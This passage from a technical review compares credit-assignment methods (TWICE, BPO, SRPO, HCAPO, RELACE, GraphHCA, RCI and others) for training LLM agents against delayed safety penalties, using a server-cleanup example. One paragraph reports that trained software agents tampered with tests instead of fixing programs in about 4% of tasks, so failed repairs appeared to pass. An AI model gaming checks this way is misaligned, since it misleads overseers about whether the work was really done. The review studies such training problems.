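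TWICE, a method introduced in *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this noise by reusing the agent's random draws. Suppose the server agent makes each choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1. It makes the bad edit if the draw at step 4 is below 0.25, and it skips the dry run if the draw at step 17 is below 0.8. In one harmed episode, the draws are 0.1 and 0.5. In a twin of this episode, the log reading at step 2 is changed but both later draws stay the same. The agent makes the same bad edit, runs the cleanup without a dry run and destroys the data again. Both runs score −1, so the log reading gets zero.

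If the trainer forks at step 4 instead, the agent resamples the edit but keeps the 0.5 for step 17. The new edit is correct three times out of four, and in those cases the data survive and the original edit gets −1.

The table shows the average credit each method gives to steps in *harmed* episodes, assuming that a different log reading doesn't change the agent's later probabilities.

| Step | GRPO | CRR | Independent fork that may repeat the action | Twin | True advantage |
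|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reading, step 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad edit, step 4 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| Log reading, step 10 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct run, step 17 | −0.8 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The twin gives the edit −0.75 here because the table leaves out near misses, the episodes in which a dry run caught the bad edit. In those episodes the twin also does a dry run, so the two runs tie and the edit scores 0. Over all episodes with a bad edit, the average is 0.8 × (−0.75) = −0.6, which is the true advantage. The average matches because TWICE, unlike CRR, lets the alternative repeat the original action.

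Reusing recorded luck would bias an estimate of the probability of harm after a particular step. TWICE avoids this bias because it uses only the difference between two runs with the same luck, and the luck varies from episode to episode.

### How TWICE matches the draws

To match two runs, TWICE adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This is more convenient than using a single number between 0 and 1, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, TWICE picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. When two runs have slightly different histories, their scores also differ slightly, and reusing the same random numbers usually gives the same token.

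The random numbers depend on the episode, the step, the line within the step and the position within the line, so the two runs still use the same numbers at the next step even if the forked step is longer than the original. With an ordinary random seed for the whole episode, one extra token would shift every later draw.

Surio and colleagues prove that reusing the draws multiplies the variance of the credit by $1-\rho$:

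$$\operatorname{Var}(D_{\text{twin}}) = (1-\rho)\operatorname{Var}(D_{\text{independent}})$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the two rewards, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two outcomes move together. For the log reading at step 2, $\rho$ is 1 and the noise disappears. For the bad edit, $\rho$ is 0.25 because a different edit often changes the outcome. The average $\rho$ in the experiments was 0.57, which fell to 0.29 with an ordinary seed.

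If an action's effect is half as large, determining whether it helped or hurt takes about four times as many pairs of runs with independent forks, but only about twice as many with twins. The figure for twins holds only if the fraction of twin pairs showing the opposite effect is no larger than the effect itself.

To test the credit each method assigned, Surio and colleagues estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions by question-answering agents, using 128 runs for each. Among decisions with a noticeable effect, GRPO gave credit with the wrong sign 31.8% of the time, CRR 21.7% and TWICE 6.9%. Part of this improvement comes from ties, which give zero credit and so don't count as wrong signs. In training, 71% of twins tied with the original, compared with 48% of CRR's forks. These ties do little harm because they don't push training in the wrong direction. In a small artificial task where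 a coin toss settled ties, one twin was no better at finding the sign than one independent fork (56% against 57%), but with 16 pairs, twins were right 89% of the time and independent forks 76%.

As tested, however, TWICE still penalizes harmless steps in harmed episodes, because the trainer adds the twin credit to the GRPO advantage. In the group of eight server episodes, a step that reads a log in a harmed episode would keep its advantage of −1.73 even if its twin scored the same. Using the twin credit alone lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, because steps without a fork then had no training signal.

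TWICE also has a more careful rule than CRR for where to fork. It makes the probability of forking a step proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{predicted chance that the outcomes differ}}{\text{cost of the fork in tokens}}}$$

and divides the resulting credit by that probability, so that steps with few forks don't count for less on average. In the server task, outcomes would differ for 30% of twins at step 4 and 8% at step 17, but a twin at step 4 has to run 17 steps instead of 4. With a perfect predictor and steps of equal cost, the trainer would fork the two about equally often.

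### Deterministic tools and long episodes

The twin needs tools that return the same result for the same command. Searches of a fixed document collection and many sandboxes do this, but live websites and services with changing data need recorded responses. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, $\rho$ fell to 0.36. Training still beat CRR by 1.7 points, because unreliable tools weaken the match between the runs without biasing the average credit.

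Long gaps between cause and harm are a bigger worry. Suppose an irrelevant change shifts the model's probabilities by 0.1% at each later token. Surio and colleagues' bound then guarantees a 37% chance of an identical continuation over 500 tokens, but a chance of less than 0.01% over 5,000. Twins may work better than this bound suggests, because different text can still lead to the same outcome. But Surio and colleagues' agents made at most eight searches, and the paper leaves tasks with dozens of tool calls for later work.

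### VinePPO and branching trees

VinePPO, an earlier method, uses continuations in place of a learned critic. As Surio and colleagues describe it, the trainer runs independent continuations from the states before and after a step and uses the change in average reward as the step's advantage. If the reward includes a penalty for harm, this is the same before-and-after comparison that replay uses to locate a cause, but with far fewer continuations. In their experiments, VinePPO ran two continuations from each boundary between steps. At the bad edit, the estimated advantage would be −0.6 with a standard error of 0.4. At a log reading between the edit and the cleanup, it would be zero with the same standard error. VinePPO's credit had the wrong sign for 18.6% of decisions, a slightly lower rate than CRR's, but VinePPO used many more tokens.

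Branching Policy Optimization, or BPO, also trains on the forks themselves. In this method, from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, the agent completes one episode, and the trainer returns to the steps where the policy was least certain. At each of them the agent tries several more actions and continues to the end. With $K$ runs from the same state, counting the original, run $k$ gets the advantage

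$$\hat A_k = G_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} G_j$$

where $G_k$ is the reward that followed. Each action is therefore compared only with others from exactly the same state, which GiGPO can do only when episodes happen to meet.

He and colleagues prove that the variance falls by an amount that depends on how much the steps before the branch affected the result. In the server task, comparing replays from a branch at steps 5 to 16 gives a quarter of the variance of comparing separate episodes. A branch at the edit does not reduce the variance, because no earlier step affected the result.

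BPO also passes a branch's advantage back to earlier steps, multiplying it by 0.95 for each step back. This can't identify an earlier mistake, because each run is compared with others that share the same past, so the advantages at a branch average zero whatever happened before it. If the trainer branches at step 17 but not at step 4, the bad edit at step 4 gets no penalty on average. Yet removing this feature lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points, which the theory doesn't explain.

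The choice of branching steps made a large difference on WebShop, the simulated shop:

| Where BPO branches | Success |
|---|---|
| Most certain steps | 60.8% |
| Random steps | 64.5% |
| Evenly spaced steps | 65.2% |
| Least certain steps | 67.8% |
| Steps chosen with a separate value model | 68.4% |

Branching where the agent is certain mostly produces near-copies of the same run, so choosing branch points by uncertainty makes sense when training for task success. But like CRR's threshold, this method misses confident mistakes. BPO also measures uncertainty only at the first token of each action. An agent that always begins step 4 with the same edit command would appear certain, even if it often gets the deletion pattern wrong.

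He et al. matched the number of runs only loosely, using eight per task for GRPO and between 7 and 13 for BPO. But the extra runs don't explain the gain, since a version with no branching and about 13 runs reached 62.4% on WebShop.

### Restarting from a suspected error

The methods above choose steps by statistical rules, but a trainer can instead ask the model where it went wrong. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), in which the model reads one of its own failed attempts and names the first faulty step. The trainer goes back to just before that step and samples four new endings. It compares these endings with one another, as in GRPO, and trains the model only on the new text, not the shared beginning. It also samples four attempts from scratch.

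Samanta and colleagues show why a good guess about which states matter could be valuable. Let $p$ be the share of visited states where some action is clearly better than the policy's usual behaviour. In their bounds, knowing exactly which states these are multiplies the number of samples needed by $p^2$. In the server task $p$ is 1/16, so training would need 1/256 as many samples.

The real guide was much less accurate. On programming problems, only about half of the model's guesses were at or before the error that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, identified. When the model was reset to one of those steps, at least one of the four new endings was correct 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the guess came after the error. Even so, SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster. A version with random resets learned no faster than GRPO, so the gain came from the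 choice of step.

For a delayed harm, guessing too late is worse than guessing too early. If the model identifies step 17 as the cause, the bad edit stays in the beginning that all the new endings share, so the resets can't penalise it and the agent learns only to do more dry runs. If the model identifies step 2, the new endings include new edits, so the agent can learn about the edit, although GRPO still spreads each ending's credit over all of its steps. Samanta and colleagues tested the method on reasoning and programming problems and left agent tasks to future work.

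### Using forks to train a critic

Another way to run fewer continuations is to fork only a sample of episodes and train a model to predict the forks' results. *FACT* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that edit videos. Its critic learns from different actions taken in the same restored project, then assigns credit in episodes without forks. *FACT* tests the critic's predictions on separate forks and weakens the update where the errors are large.

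FACT also separates the agent's choice from luck in the tools:

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)}_{\text{effect of the choice}} + \underbrace{V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{luck in execution}}$$

$V$ is the average final score from a state, and $Q$ is the average after a particular action. In the server variant where the cleanup program crashes half the time, FACT would train the agent only on the 0.1 rise in harm probability from choosing the direct run, not the 0.5 from luck. With its largest model, which has 9 billion parameters, FACT modestly improved video quality over GRPO, from 2.11 to 2.21 on a five-point scale.

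### None of these methods has been tested on a safety penalty

The papers on CRR, TWICE, BPO, SRPO and FACT report training on correct answers, completed tasks or preferred videos. None reports a run with a safety penalty. The VinePPO runs in the TWICE and BPO papers also used task reward.

| Method | Where the trainer forks | Extra cost | Result compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRR | Up to four uncertain steps, preferably edits | 71% more chip time for the same number of episodes | 41.7% against 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified, in equal time |
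| TWICE | Steps where the outcome is likely to change, relative to cost | 1.7 times the tokens | 42.7% against 37.4% on seven sets of questions |
| VinePPO | Every step boundary | 3.2 times the tokens | 40.8% against 37.4% on the same questions |
| BPO | The least certain steps | Snapshots add 0.6% to 4.2% to running time | 29.8% against 24.0% on SWE-bench Verified |
| SRPO | The model's guess at its first error | About the same number of runs | Same pass rates two to three times faster on programming problems |

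The models and training tasks differ, so only the TWICE and VinePPO rows are directly comparable. CRR reached 40.3% on those questions with the same number of tokens as TWICE.

The formulas also work with a negative reward, but harm is usually much rarer than task failure. If 1% of episodes end in harm, most forks of safe episodes will also end safely and provide no information. TWICE partly helps because its forking probability can depend on how the episode ended. A trainer could fork every episode that ended in harm and only 5% of the safe ones. Dividing the credit from the forked safe episodes by 0.05 would keep the average credit correct, but it would add noise, because the occasional safe episode whose twin ended in harm would count twenty times.

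A trainer also has to combine safety with usefulness. If the only reward is a penalty for harm, a fork where the agent gives up scores the same as one where it cleans the server properly. Li and colleagues note that CRR's formula needs extending for rewards with several parts. A simple extension would be to check each fork for both task success and harm, which needs no extra continuations.

Finer credit assignment also can't correct a check that misses the harm. Li and colleagues found that software agents tampered with the tests instead of repairing the program in about 3.9% of benchmark tasks after training with CRR and 4.3% after GRPO. Such tampering can make a failed repair appear to pass. If the check accepts the tampered result, a fork that repairs the program scores no better, so the contrast doesn't penalize the tampering.

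## Can the known outcome reveal the responsible step without replay?

Unlike forks, hindsight credit assignment doesn't require the trainer to restore the environment or have enough compute to run the agent again. It compares an action's probability under the policy with its probability given how the episode ended. In the server task, the agent makes the bad edit in a quarter of all episodes but in every episode that ends in harm, which suggests that the edit is a cause.

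### From Bayes' rule to the advantage

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, derived the method from Bayes' rule. Let $h(a \mid s, \text{harm})$ be the hindsight probability, meaning the probability that the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, given that the episode ended in harm. Bayes' rule gives

$$h(a \mid s, \text{harm}) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,\Pr(\text{harm} \mid s, a)}{\Pr(\text{harm} \mid s)}$$

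Dividing both sides by the ordinary probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the hindsight ratio:

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, \text{harm})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{harm} \mid s, a)}{\Pr(\text{harm} \mid s)}$$

The right-hand side is the harm probability after the action divided by the harm probability before the choice. For the bad edit, the left-hand side is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, and the right-hand side is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

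Now suppose the agent sorts a log by date at step 10 half the time. It also sorts it by date in half of the harmed episodes, so the ratio is 1. An irrelevant choice always has a ratio of 1, however soon the harm follows.

The comparison stays within one situation, where the policy picks the action at random, so episodes with the bad edit don't differ systematically from the others in anything that happened before the edit. The comparison therefore shows a cause, where one like it would normally show only a correlation.

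To get the advantage, Harutyunyan and colleagues average over the episodes in which the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z \;\middle|\; s, a\right]$$

Here $Z$ is the total reward from that point on, which in the server task is −1 for harm and 0 otherwise. A harmed episode with the bad edit contributes (1 − 0.25) × (−1) = −0.75. An episode in which a dry run catches the edit contributes zero. Since 80% of bad edits lead to harm, the average contribution is 0.8 × (−0.75) = −0.6, which is the edit's true advantage.

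| Action | Ordinary probability | Probability given harm | Ratio | Credit in a harmed episode | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit, step 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| Log sorted by date, step 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct run after the bad edit, step 17 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In harmed episodes, these credits match the averages that TWICE gets from its twin runs, but they require no forks.

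The formula doesn't work for the safe choices. Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof assumes that the action could have led to every possible return, but a correct edit never leads to harm. Every episode with a correct edit has $Z = 0$, so the formula gives the edit zero instead of +0.2. It also gives the dry run after a bad edit zero instead of +0.8. The average update still points in the right direction, but it is only 75% of its proper size at step 4 and 20% at step 17.

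A second formula in their appendix avoids the problem by averaging over all episodes that pass through $s$, whichever action the agent took there. It gives the average reward after an action, and subtracting the average reward from $s$ gives

$$A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{h(a \mid s, Z)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right) Z \;\middle|\; s\right]$$

Each harmed episode now contributes −3 to the bad edit and +1 to the correct edit, although the agent made only one of them. A fifth of episodes end in harm, so the averages over all episodes are −0.6 and +0.2. The trainer has to score actions that the agent didn't take, which is easy when there is a short list of possible actions but not when an action can be any piece of text.

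### Where the hindsight probability comes from

Harutyunyan and colleagues train a separate model to predict the agent's action from the situation and the final result. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is easier than simulating the environment because the model only predicts an action.

But this information has to come from other episodes, because every action the agent took in a single harmed episode has a frequency of 100%, so the outcome alone can't distinguish the edit from the log reading. With 25 harmed episodes, the estimated ratio for an action that the agent takes half the time and that has no effect on the harm averages 1, with a standard error of 0.2. If harm occurs in 1% of episodes, collecting 25 harmed ones takes about 2,500 episodes.

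By then the policy may have changed. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) explain that hindsight probabilities shift as the policy learns, so trainers typically fit the hindsight model only to the latest episodes. They suggest that inaccurate hindsight models may be the main obstacle to wider use of these methods. As one remedy, they describe a model that learns only a correction to the policy's own probabilities. Where it has learned no correction, its probabilities match the policy's and their ratio is 1, so an unfamiliar step gets no credit or blame.

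In one of Harutyunyan and colleagues' test tasks, which resembles a delayed harm, the agent's first choice decides whether the last state brings a reward or a penalty, and all the states in between look the same. A method that relied on a critic's predictions from those intermediate states could not learn the task. When the intermediate rewards were noisy, the most robust method was a version of hindsight credit assignment that conditions on later states instead of the return. The return-based version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to model the noise too. A single penalty at the end of an episode would not cause this problem.

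### Removing luck and irrelevant detail

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) uses hindsight to separate skill from luck. In its example, Alice plays football badly with strangers, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. An ordinary policy gradient reinforces everything Alice did. Alice could not have known Megan's skill beforehand, but the trainer can include it in the baseline afterwards. The baseline then predicts the win, so Alice's actions get almost no credit.

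The same approach works for the server variant in which the cleanup program crashes harmlessly half the time, provided the crash depends on the server and not on the agent's choice. At step 17, after a bad edit, the average reward is −0.4. With that as the baseline, a direct run gets an advantage estimate of −0.6 if the program works and +0.4 if it crashes. A trainer who knows whether the program crashed can instead use a baseline of −0.8 when it works and 0 when it crashes, which gives estimates of −0.2 and 0. Both methods average −0.1, the correct advantage, but the second has much less noise.

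Mesnard and colleagues prove that adding information to the baseline never increases the variance of the credit if that information is independent of the agent's action, given the situation. The data loss doesn't meet that condition, because the edit affects it. If the trainer included the data loss in the baseline, the baseline would equal the reward in every episode, and every step would get zero credit. For such cases, they also give a correction that multiplies the baseline by the ordinary probability of the action divided by its hindsight probability. With the final reward as the added information, this correction yields Harutyunyan and colleagues' return formula.

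Conditioning on a later state causes a different problem. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if a state reveals every earlier action, hindsight credit assignment becomes REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without a baseline. A server's final state could easily reveal every action, because its command history lists everything the agent did. Given that history, the probability that the agent sorted the log by date is 1, so this harmless choice has a ratio of 2 and appears to have contributed to the harm.

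Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward instead, or on a description of what produced it. Its contribution coefficient is the hindsight ratio minus 1, so an irrelevant action gets zero. In a simplified setting with a single rewarded step, they prove that conditioning on the reward gives the least noise. The description matters when different events have the same reward. If a trainer gives −1 both for deleting customer data and for leaking a password, conditioning on the number mixes the steps that lead to each, so it would be better to condition on which harm occurred.

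Meulemans and colleagues also warn that the return-based formula is biased in many environments, as it is for the correct edit. Ramesh and colleagues found that COCOA has a weakness in tasks with noisy intermediate rewards. It treats the reward immediately after an action as REINFORCE does, which can obscure the rest of the signal. When an episode has a single penalty at the end, their corrected version differs from COCOA only at the last step. They also found that ordinary actor-critic methods, which use a trained critic, remain preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action.

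### HCAPO: asking the model to score its own actions

All of these methods used small environments with short lists of actions. HCAPO, a method from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, replaces the trained hindsight model with the agent's own language model. It works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task eight times. In the household and shopping tests, a success earns 10 and a failure 0.
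2. The trainer adds the successful outcome to the prompt at each step. The model then computes the probability of the action it originally took, without generating new text.
3. The trainer averages over the action's tokens to get a hindsight score.
4. The trainer divides each score by the average score in the episode and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
5. The trainer multiplies this number by the discounted reward, standardises the result within the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

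For an action $a_t$ of $n$ tokens, the hindsight score is

$$\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t) = \left(p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/(5n)}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives the action's $j$-th token when its prompt includes the successful outcome, and the 5 is a temperature setting that brings the scores closer together. The remaining steps are

$$\rho_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_k \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)},\ 0.8,\ 1.2\right), \qquad Q^H_t = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t} R$$

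$$A_t = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \omega\,\frac{Q^H_t - \mu_H}{\sigma_H}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, the weight $\omega$ is 1, and $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the group's mean and standard deviation of $Q^H$.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from matching states, reached 90.8% and 72.8%. Scoring the actions took about 8.3% of the training time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, success rose as the hindsight term got more weight, from 72.8% with none to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% at full weight.

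*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that HCAPO never computes the action's ordinary probability, which is the denominator of the ratio in Bayes' rule. HCAPO divides by an episode average instead, on the grounds that an action's ordinary probability equals its hindsight probability averaged over all outcomes. But HCAPO's average is taken over different steps with the same outcome. Suppose the server agent always measures disk use at the start. That command has a hindsight probability of 1, like the bad edit, so with perfect scores HCAPO would treat the two alike, even though the true ratio is 1 for the command and 4 for the edit.

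### What would have to change for a harm penalty

HCAPO conditions on success and multiplies by the reward. A failed episode has a reward of zero, so $Q^H$ is zero at every step. Subtracting the group's mean makes those values negative, but they still don't depend on the hindsight scores, so they can't help locate the mistake. HCAPO therefore uses hindsight to identify the steps that mattered in successful episodes, but not the errors in failed ones.

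With the server penalty, safe episodes have a reward of zero and harmed ones −1, so the hindsight term would act where the trainer needs it. A trainer would still have to change most of the method:

- The prompt must describe the harm, for example that the customer data are missing, instead of a success.
- The model must score each action without the outcome as well, to supply the denominator.
- The ratio must cover the whole command. In a ten-token command, a ratio of 4 becomes 1.15 after averaging over tokens, and 1.03 with HCAPO's temperature.
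- The limits must be wider. The bad edit's ratio is 4 and the direct run's is 1.25, but a cap of 1.2 would make them equal.
- The credit must be $(1 - 1/\rho_t)R$ instead of $\rho_t R$. An irrelevant step has a ratio of 1, so $\rho_t R$ would give it the whole penalty.

Using $\rho_t R$ also counts the same evidence twice. Harutyunyan and colleagues multiply by the ratio when they average over all episodes, whichever action each contains. HCAPO multiplies by it only for actions the agent took, and harm is already more common in episodes with a dangerous action. With exact ratios, $\rho_t R$ would average 0.8 × 4 × (−1) = −3.2 for the bad edit, while the average reward after it is only −0.8.

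HCAPO also sets negative hindsight corrections to zero in successful episodes. This protects useful steps from noise, but it would prevent the agent from learning from near misses. If a dry run catches the bad edit, the episode succeeds, so HCAPO would remove any hindsight penalty on the edit.

### RELACE and GraphHCA

RELACE, Chakrabarti and Indurthi's method, adds the missing denominator, which is the model's score for each action given its original prompt. The model scores the action again with the final result added to the prompt, and the trainer divides the second score by the first. The trainer then divides this ratio by the episode's average, applies the same limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies by the discounted reward. Finally, RELACE compares the results of actions taken from similar states, as GiGPO does, and adds the GRPO advantage.

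In a WebShop test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, weighting by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8% success, and the full method with the denominator gave 79.4%. This supports including the denominator, although the standard deviation of the full method's result was 2.7 points. The comparison with GiGPO, which had 73.8% success, is less clear because RELACE used a discount factor of 0.6 and GiGPO used 0.95. At 0.6, adding one step to an episode changes an earlier action's discounted reward by more than the permitted range of the hindsight ratio.

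RELACE shows the model the outcome of failed episodes too. But Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that a zero reward makes every hindsight-weighted reward zero, whatever the scores are.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid scoring actions with a language model. They use the other side of Bayes' rule:

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability of success from a state and $s'$ is the state after the action. The equation is exact if the environment is deterministic and the chance of success depends only on the current state. It also shows that an exact hindsight ratio contains the same information as the success probabilities before and after a step, which a trainer could measure by replay.

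Zhu and colleagues' GraphHCA joins the group's episodes into one graph, as GRAFT does, and estimates $\Phi$ for each state from the states that followed it. GRAFT credits a step with the difference between two such values, while GraphHCA uses the logarithm of their ratio. Because successful and failed episodes share states, a step in a failed episode can get its own negative credit. GraphHCA's extra computation takes 0.062% of the training time.

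For a safety penalty, the logarithm can put more blame on the step where the harm occurs than on the step that caused it. If $\Phi$ is the chance of a safe ending, the bad edit lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2, and the direct run lowers it from 0.2 to zero. GraphHCA replaces zero with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite. Ignoring its discount, the edit's credit is −1.4 and the direct run's is −3.0, about twice the blame. If the trainer tracks the probability of harm instead, the logarithms are 1.4 for the edit and 0.2 for the run. Subtracting the probabilities instead of taking logarithms gives changes of size 0.6 for the edit and 0.2 for the run in both cases.

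GraphHCA then standardises the credits of all actions taken from the same state, which discards the size of the effect. When the agent chooses between two actions, the standardised credits depend only on how often it takes each one. The bad edit gets −1.73, and would get the same credit if it raised the risk by one percentage point instead of 60. A harmless choice can also get a large penalty if the estimates for its two branches differ slightly by chance.

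In GraphHCA, Zhu and colleagues found that averaging over everything that followed a state led to 95.7% success on ALFWorld, compared with 90.1% when counting only the best continuation. This result is useful for safety because counting only the best continuation, as GraphGPO also does, would miss most of the danger of the bad edit. However, GraphHCA gives no step credit at states that occur only once. Like GRAFT, it also can't locate the bad edit if the trainer's way of matching states hides the faulty configuration.

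The table gives results with the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the GRPO results that each paper used for comparison.

| Method | How it estimates the ratio | ALFWorld | WebShop | GRPO on the same two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | Action score with the outcome, divided by the episode average | 91.4% | 73.8% | 77.6%, 66.1% |
| RELACE | Action score with the outcome, divided by the score without it | 97.7% | 82.3% | 83.3%, 75.0% |
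| GraphHCA | Success probability after the step, divided by that before | 96.9% | 82.4% | 73.4%, 75.4% |

The GRPO results vary by about ten points between papers. On WebShop, two of the three are higher than HCAPO's result, so HCAPO's gain there may come from a weak comparison run. On ALFWorld, HCAPO's result is well above all three. Every method in the table trained on task success, not on a penalty for harm.

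*TreeHCA* (2026) also estimates the right-hand side of Bayes' rule, but with a language model. It measures the probability the model assigns to the task's correct answer before and after each step, including any tool output. For a harm penalty, the trainer could replace the correct answer with a statement that the customer data are missing. The probability of that statement would rise at step 4 only if the model recognised that the deletion pattern was too broad. Otherwise it would rise at step 17.

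### Does the model find causes or related words?

A hindsight model trained on many episodes learns which actions came before harm. A language model given the outcome in its prompt relies mostly on general knowledge of what such an outcome involves, so it may favour steps that merely sound related. If the outcome is missing customer data, for example, it might score a harmless command that lists the customer folders above the edit that caused the loss, because the edit's deletion pattern doesn't contain the word "customer".

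Tests of HCAPO provide some evidence for this worry. On ALFWorld, the model easily identified the final cleaning of an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to the early steps that made it possible, such as walking to a place or opening a container. The bad edit is also an early preparatory step. HCAPO's optional remedy, which averages each step's value with that of the next step, raised success from 91.4% to 96.9% with the larger model but only from 87.0% to 87.2% with the smaller one. It also moves credit back by only one step, and the bad edit comes 13 steps before the harm.

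The wording of RELACE's hindsight prompt adds another difficulty, because it replaces the agent's task with an instruction to reach the observed final state. The model then scores what an agent would do if it wanted that result, which is different from what an agent probably did if the result was an accident. For the server, the instruction would be to reach a state in which the customer data are gone. An agent with that aim might delete the folder, so the model could rate an accidental mistake in a configuration file as unlikely. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might also give low probabilities to every action.

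RELACE's training measurements suggest that adding the outcome to the prompt distorts the scores. Over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the agent's actions had an average score of 0.921 with the original prompt and 0.279 with the outcome added. With true conditional probabilities, learning the outcome should on average make the actions that preceded it more likely. The gap narrowed during training, but in the last 50 of 200 steps the averages were still 0.924 and 0.687. Dividing by the episode's average ratio removes a shift that affects all steps equally, but not one that affects some actions more than others. HCAPO's paper also acknowledges that adding the outcome gives the model somewhat unfamiliar input.

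HCAPO's hindsight scores must carry some useful information, though, because training with them improved task success and giving them more weight improved it further. HCAPO's agents also needed fewer steps on WebShop, about 5.8 compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which suggests that the method discouraged useless actions. Part of this reduction could come from the discount, which favours short episodes even without hindsight. The same paper reports a falling share of redundant actions, but it defines redundancy by the hindsight score, so this is not independent evidence.

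Higher task success doesn't show that the scores identify causes. A method can help training by favouring actions that generally suit the goal, even if it misses the step that decided the outcome of a particular episode. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measuring retrospective relevance, not causal contribution, and leave the relation between the scores and the actions' usefulness to future work.

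A trainer could test this directly on decisions whose advantages are known from many continuations, such as the 1,036 that Surio and colleagues measured. For delayed harm, a simpler check is to give the customer folder a neutral name throughout the transcript and the outcome description. The agent's edit would still cause the same loss, so a score that tracked causes should hardly change.

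## Can a model trained on whole-episode safety labels score single steps?

A safety critic scores the risk of a step or a prefix without forks or a hindsight prompt, and once it is trained, scoring another step takes very little compute. Training it is difficult because the check at the end of an episode gives only one label, safe or unsafe, and the critic has to learn from such labels how much each step mattered.

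A model can learn to score single steps from the labels of many episodes, though not from one harmed episode alone. In the server task, four fifths of the episodes with the bad edit end in harm, and none of the others do. A critic that predicts the label from the prefix will predict better if its score rises after the bad edit at step 4.

### Splitting one label among the steps

This idea is older than language-model agents. RUDDER, a method from 2019, trains a network to predict the total reward of an episode and credits each step with the change in the prediction. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, apply it to safety. Their method, RCI, starts from a fixed set of recordings in which a monitor stopped each unsafe episode at the first violation:

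1. The trainer labels an episode 1 if the monitor stopped it and 0 otherwise.
2. A recurrent network, which reads one step at a time and carries a summary forward, learns to predict the label.
3. The trainer sets each step's cost to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. If the final prediction differs from the label, the trainer adds the difference to the last step.
5. A standard algorithm trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

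If $\hat C(h_t)$ is the prediction after step $t$, the cost of every step but the last is

$$\tilde c_t = \hat C(h_t) - \hat C(h_{t-1})$$

The prediction before the first step counts as zero. With perfect predictions, a server episode that ends in harm has harm scores of 0.2 at step 1, 0.6 at the bad edit and 0.2 at the direct run. The 0.2 at step 1 is the average risk, so it appears in every episode. A correct edit cancels it by scoring −0.2. If a dry run catches the bad edit, the dry run scores −0.8 and the episode's scores sum to zero.

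Because of the fourth step, the costs add up to the label however poor the predictions are. Gelo and colleagues prove that the best policy is therefore the same as under the original labels. But the proof doesn't establish which steps receive the costs. It would hold even for a network that always predicted zero, which would put the whole cost on the last step. That is the harm step, because the monitor stops the episode there. The training loss scores only the prediction for the complete episode, so the network's predictions for partial episodes depend on how it generalises. If the loss scored the prediction after every step by its squared error, the ideal prediction would be the harm probability.

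Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to avoid a hazard, using 5,000 recorded episodes for each. They report about five times fewer violations. On the highway, a cost model trained on the raw labels predicted almost no cost until a collision was close, while RCI's predictions rose gradually as the car approached traffic. They found no statistically significant loss of reward, but they did only a few training runs per method, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss.

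### TraCeS and its product of factors

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) addresses tasks where nobody can specify how unsafe a single step is. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole, and whether that is acceptable depends on speed, weather and traffic. A person can still judge whether the whole drive stayed within acceptable limits.

TraCeS estimates the probability that no violation has happened yet. It writes this probability as a product of one factor per step:

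$$\hat P(\text{no violation by step } t) = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_t, \qquad 0 \le f_k \le 1$$

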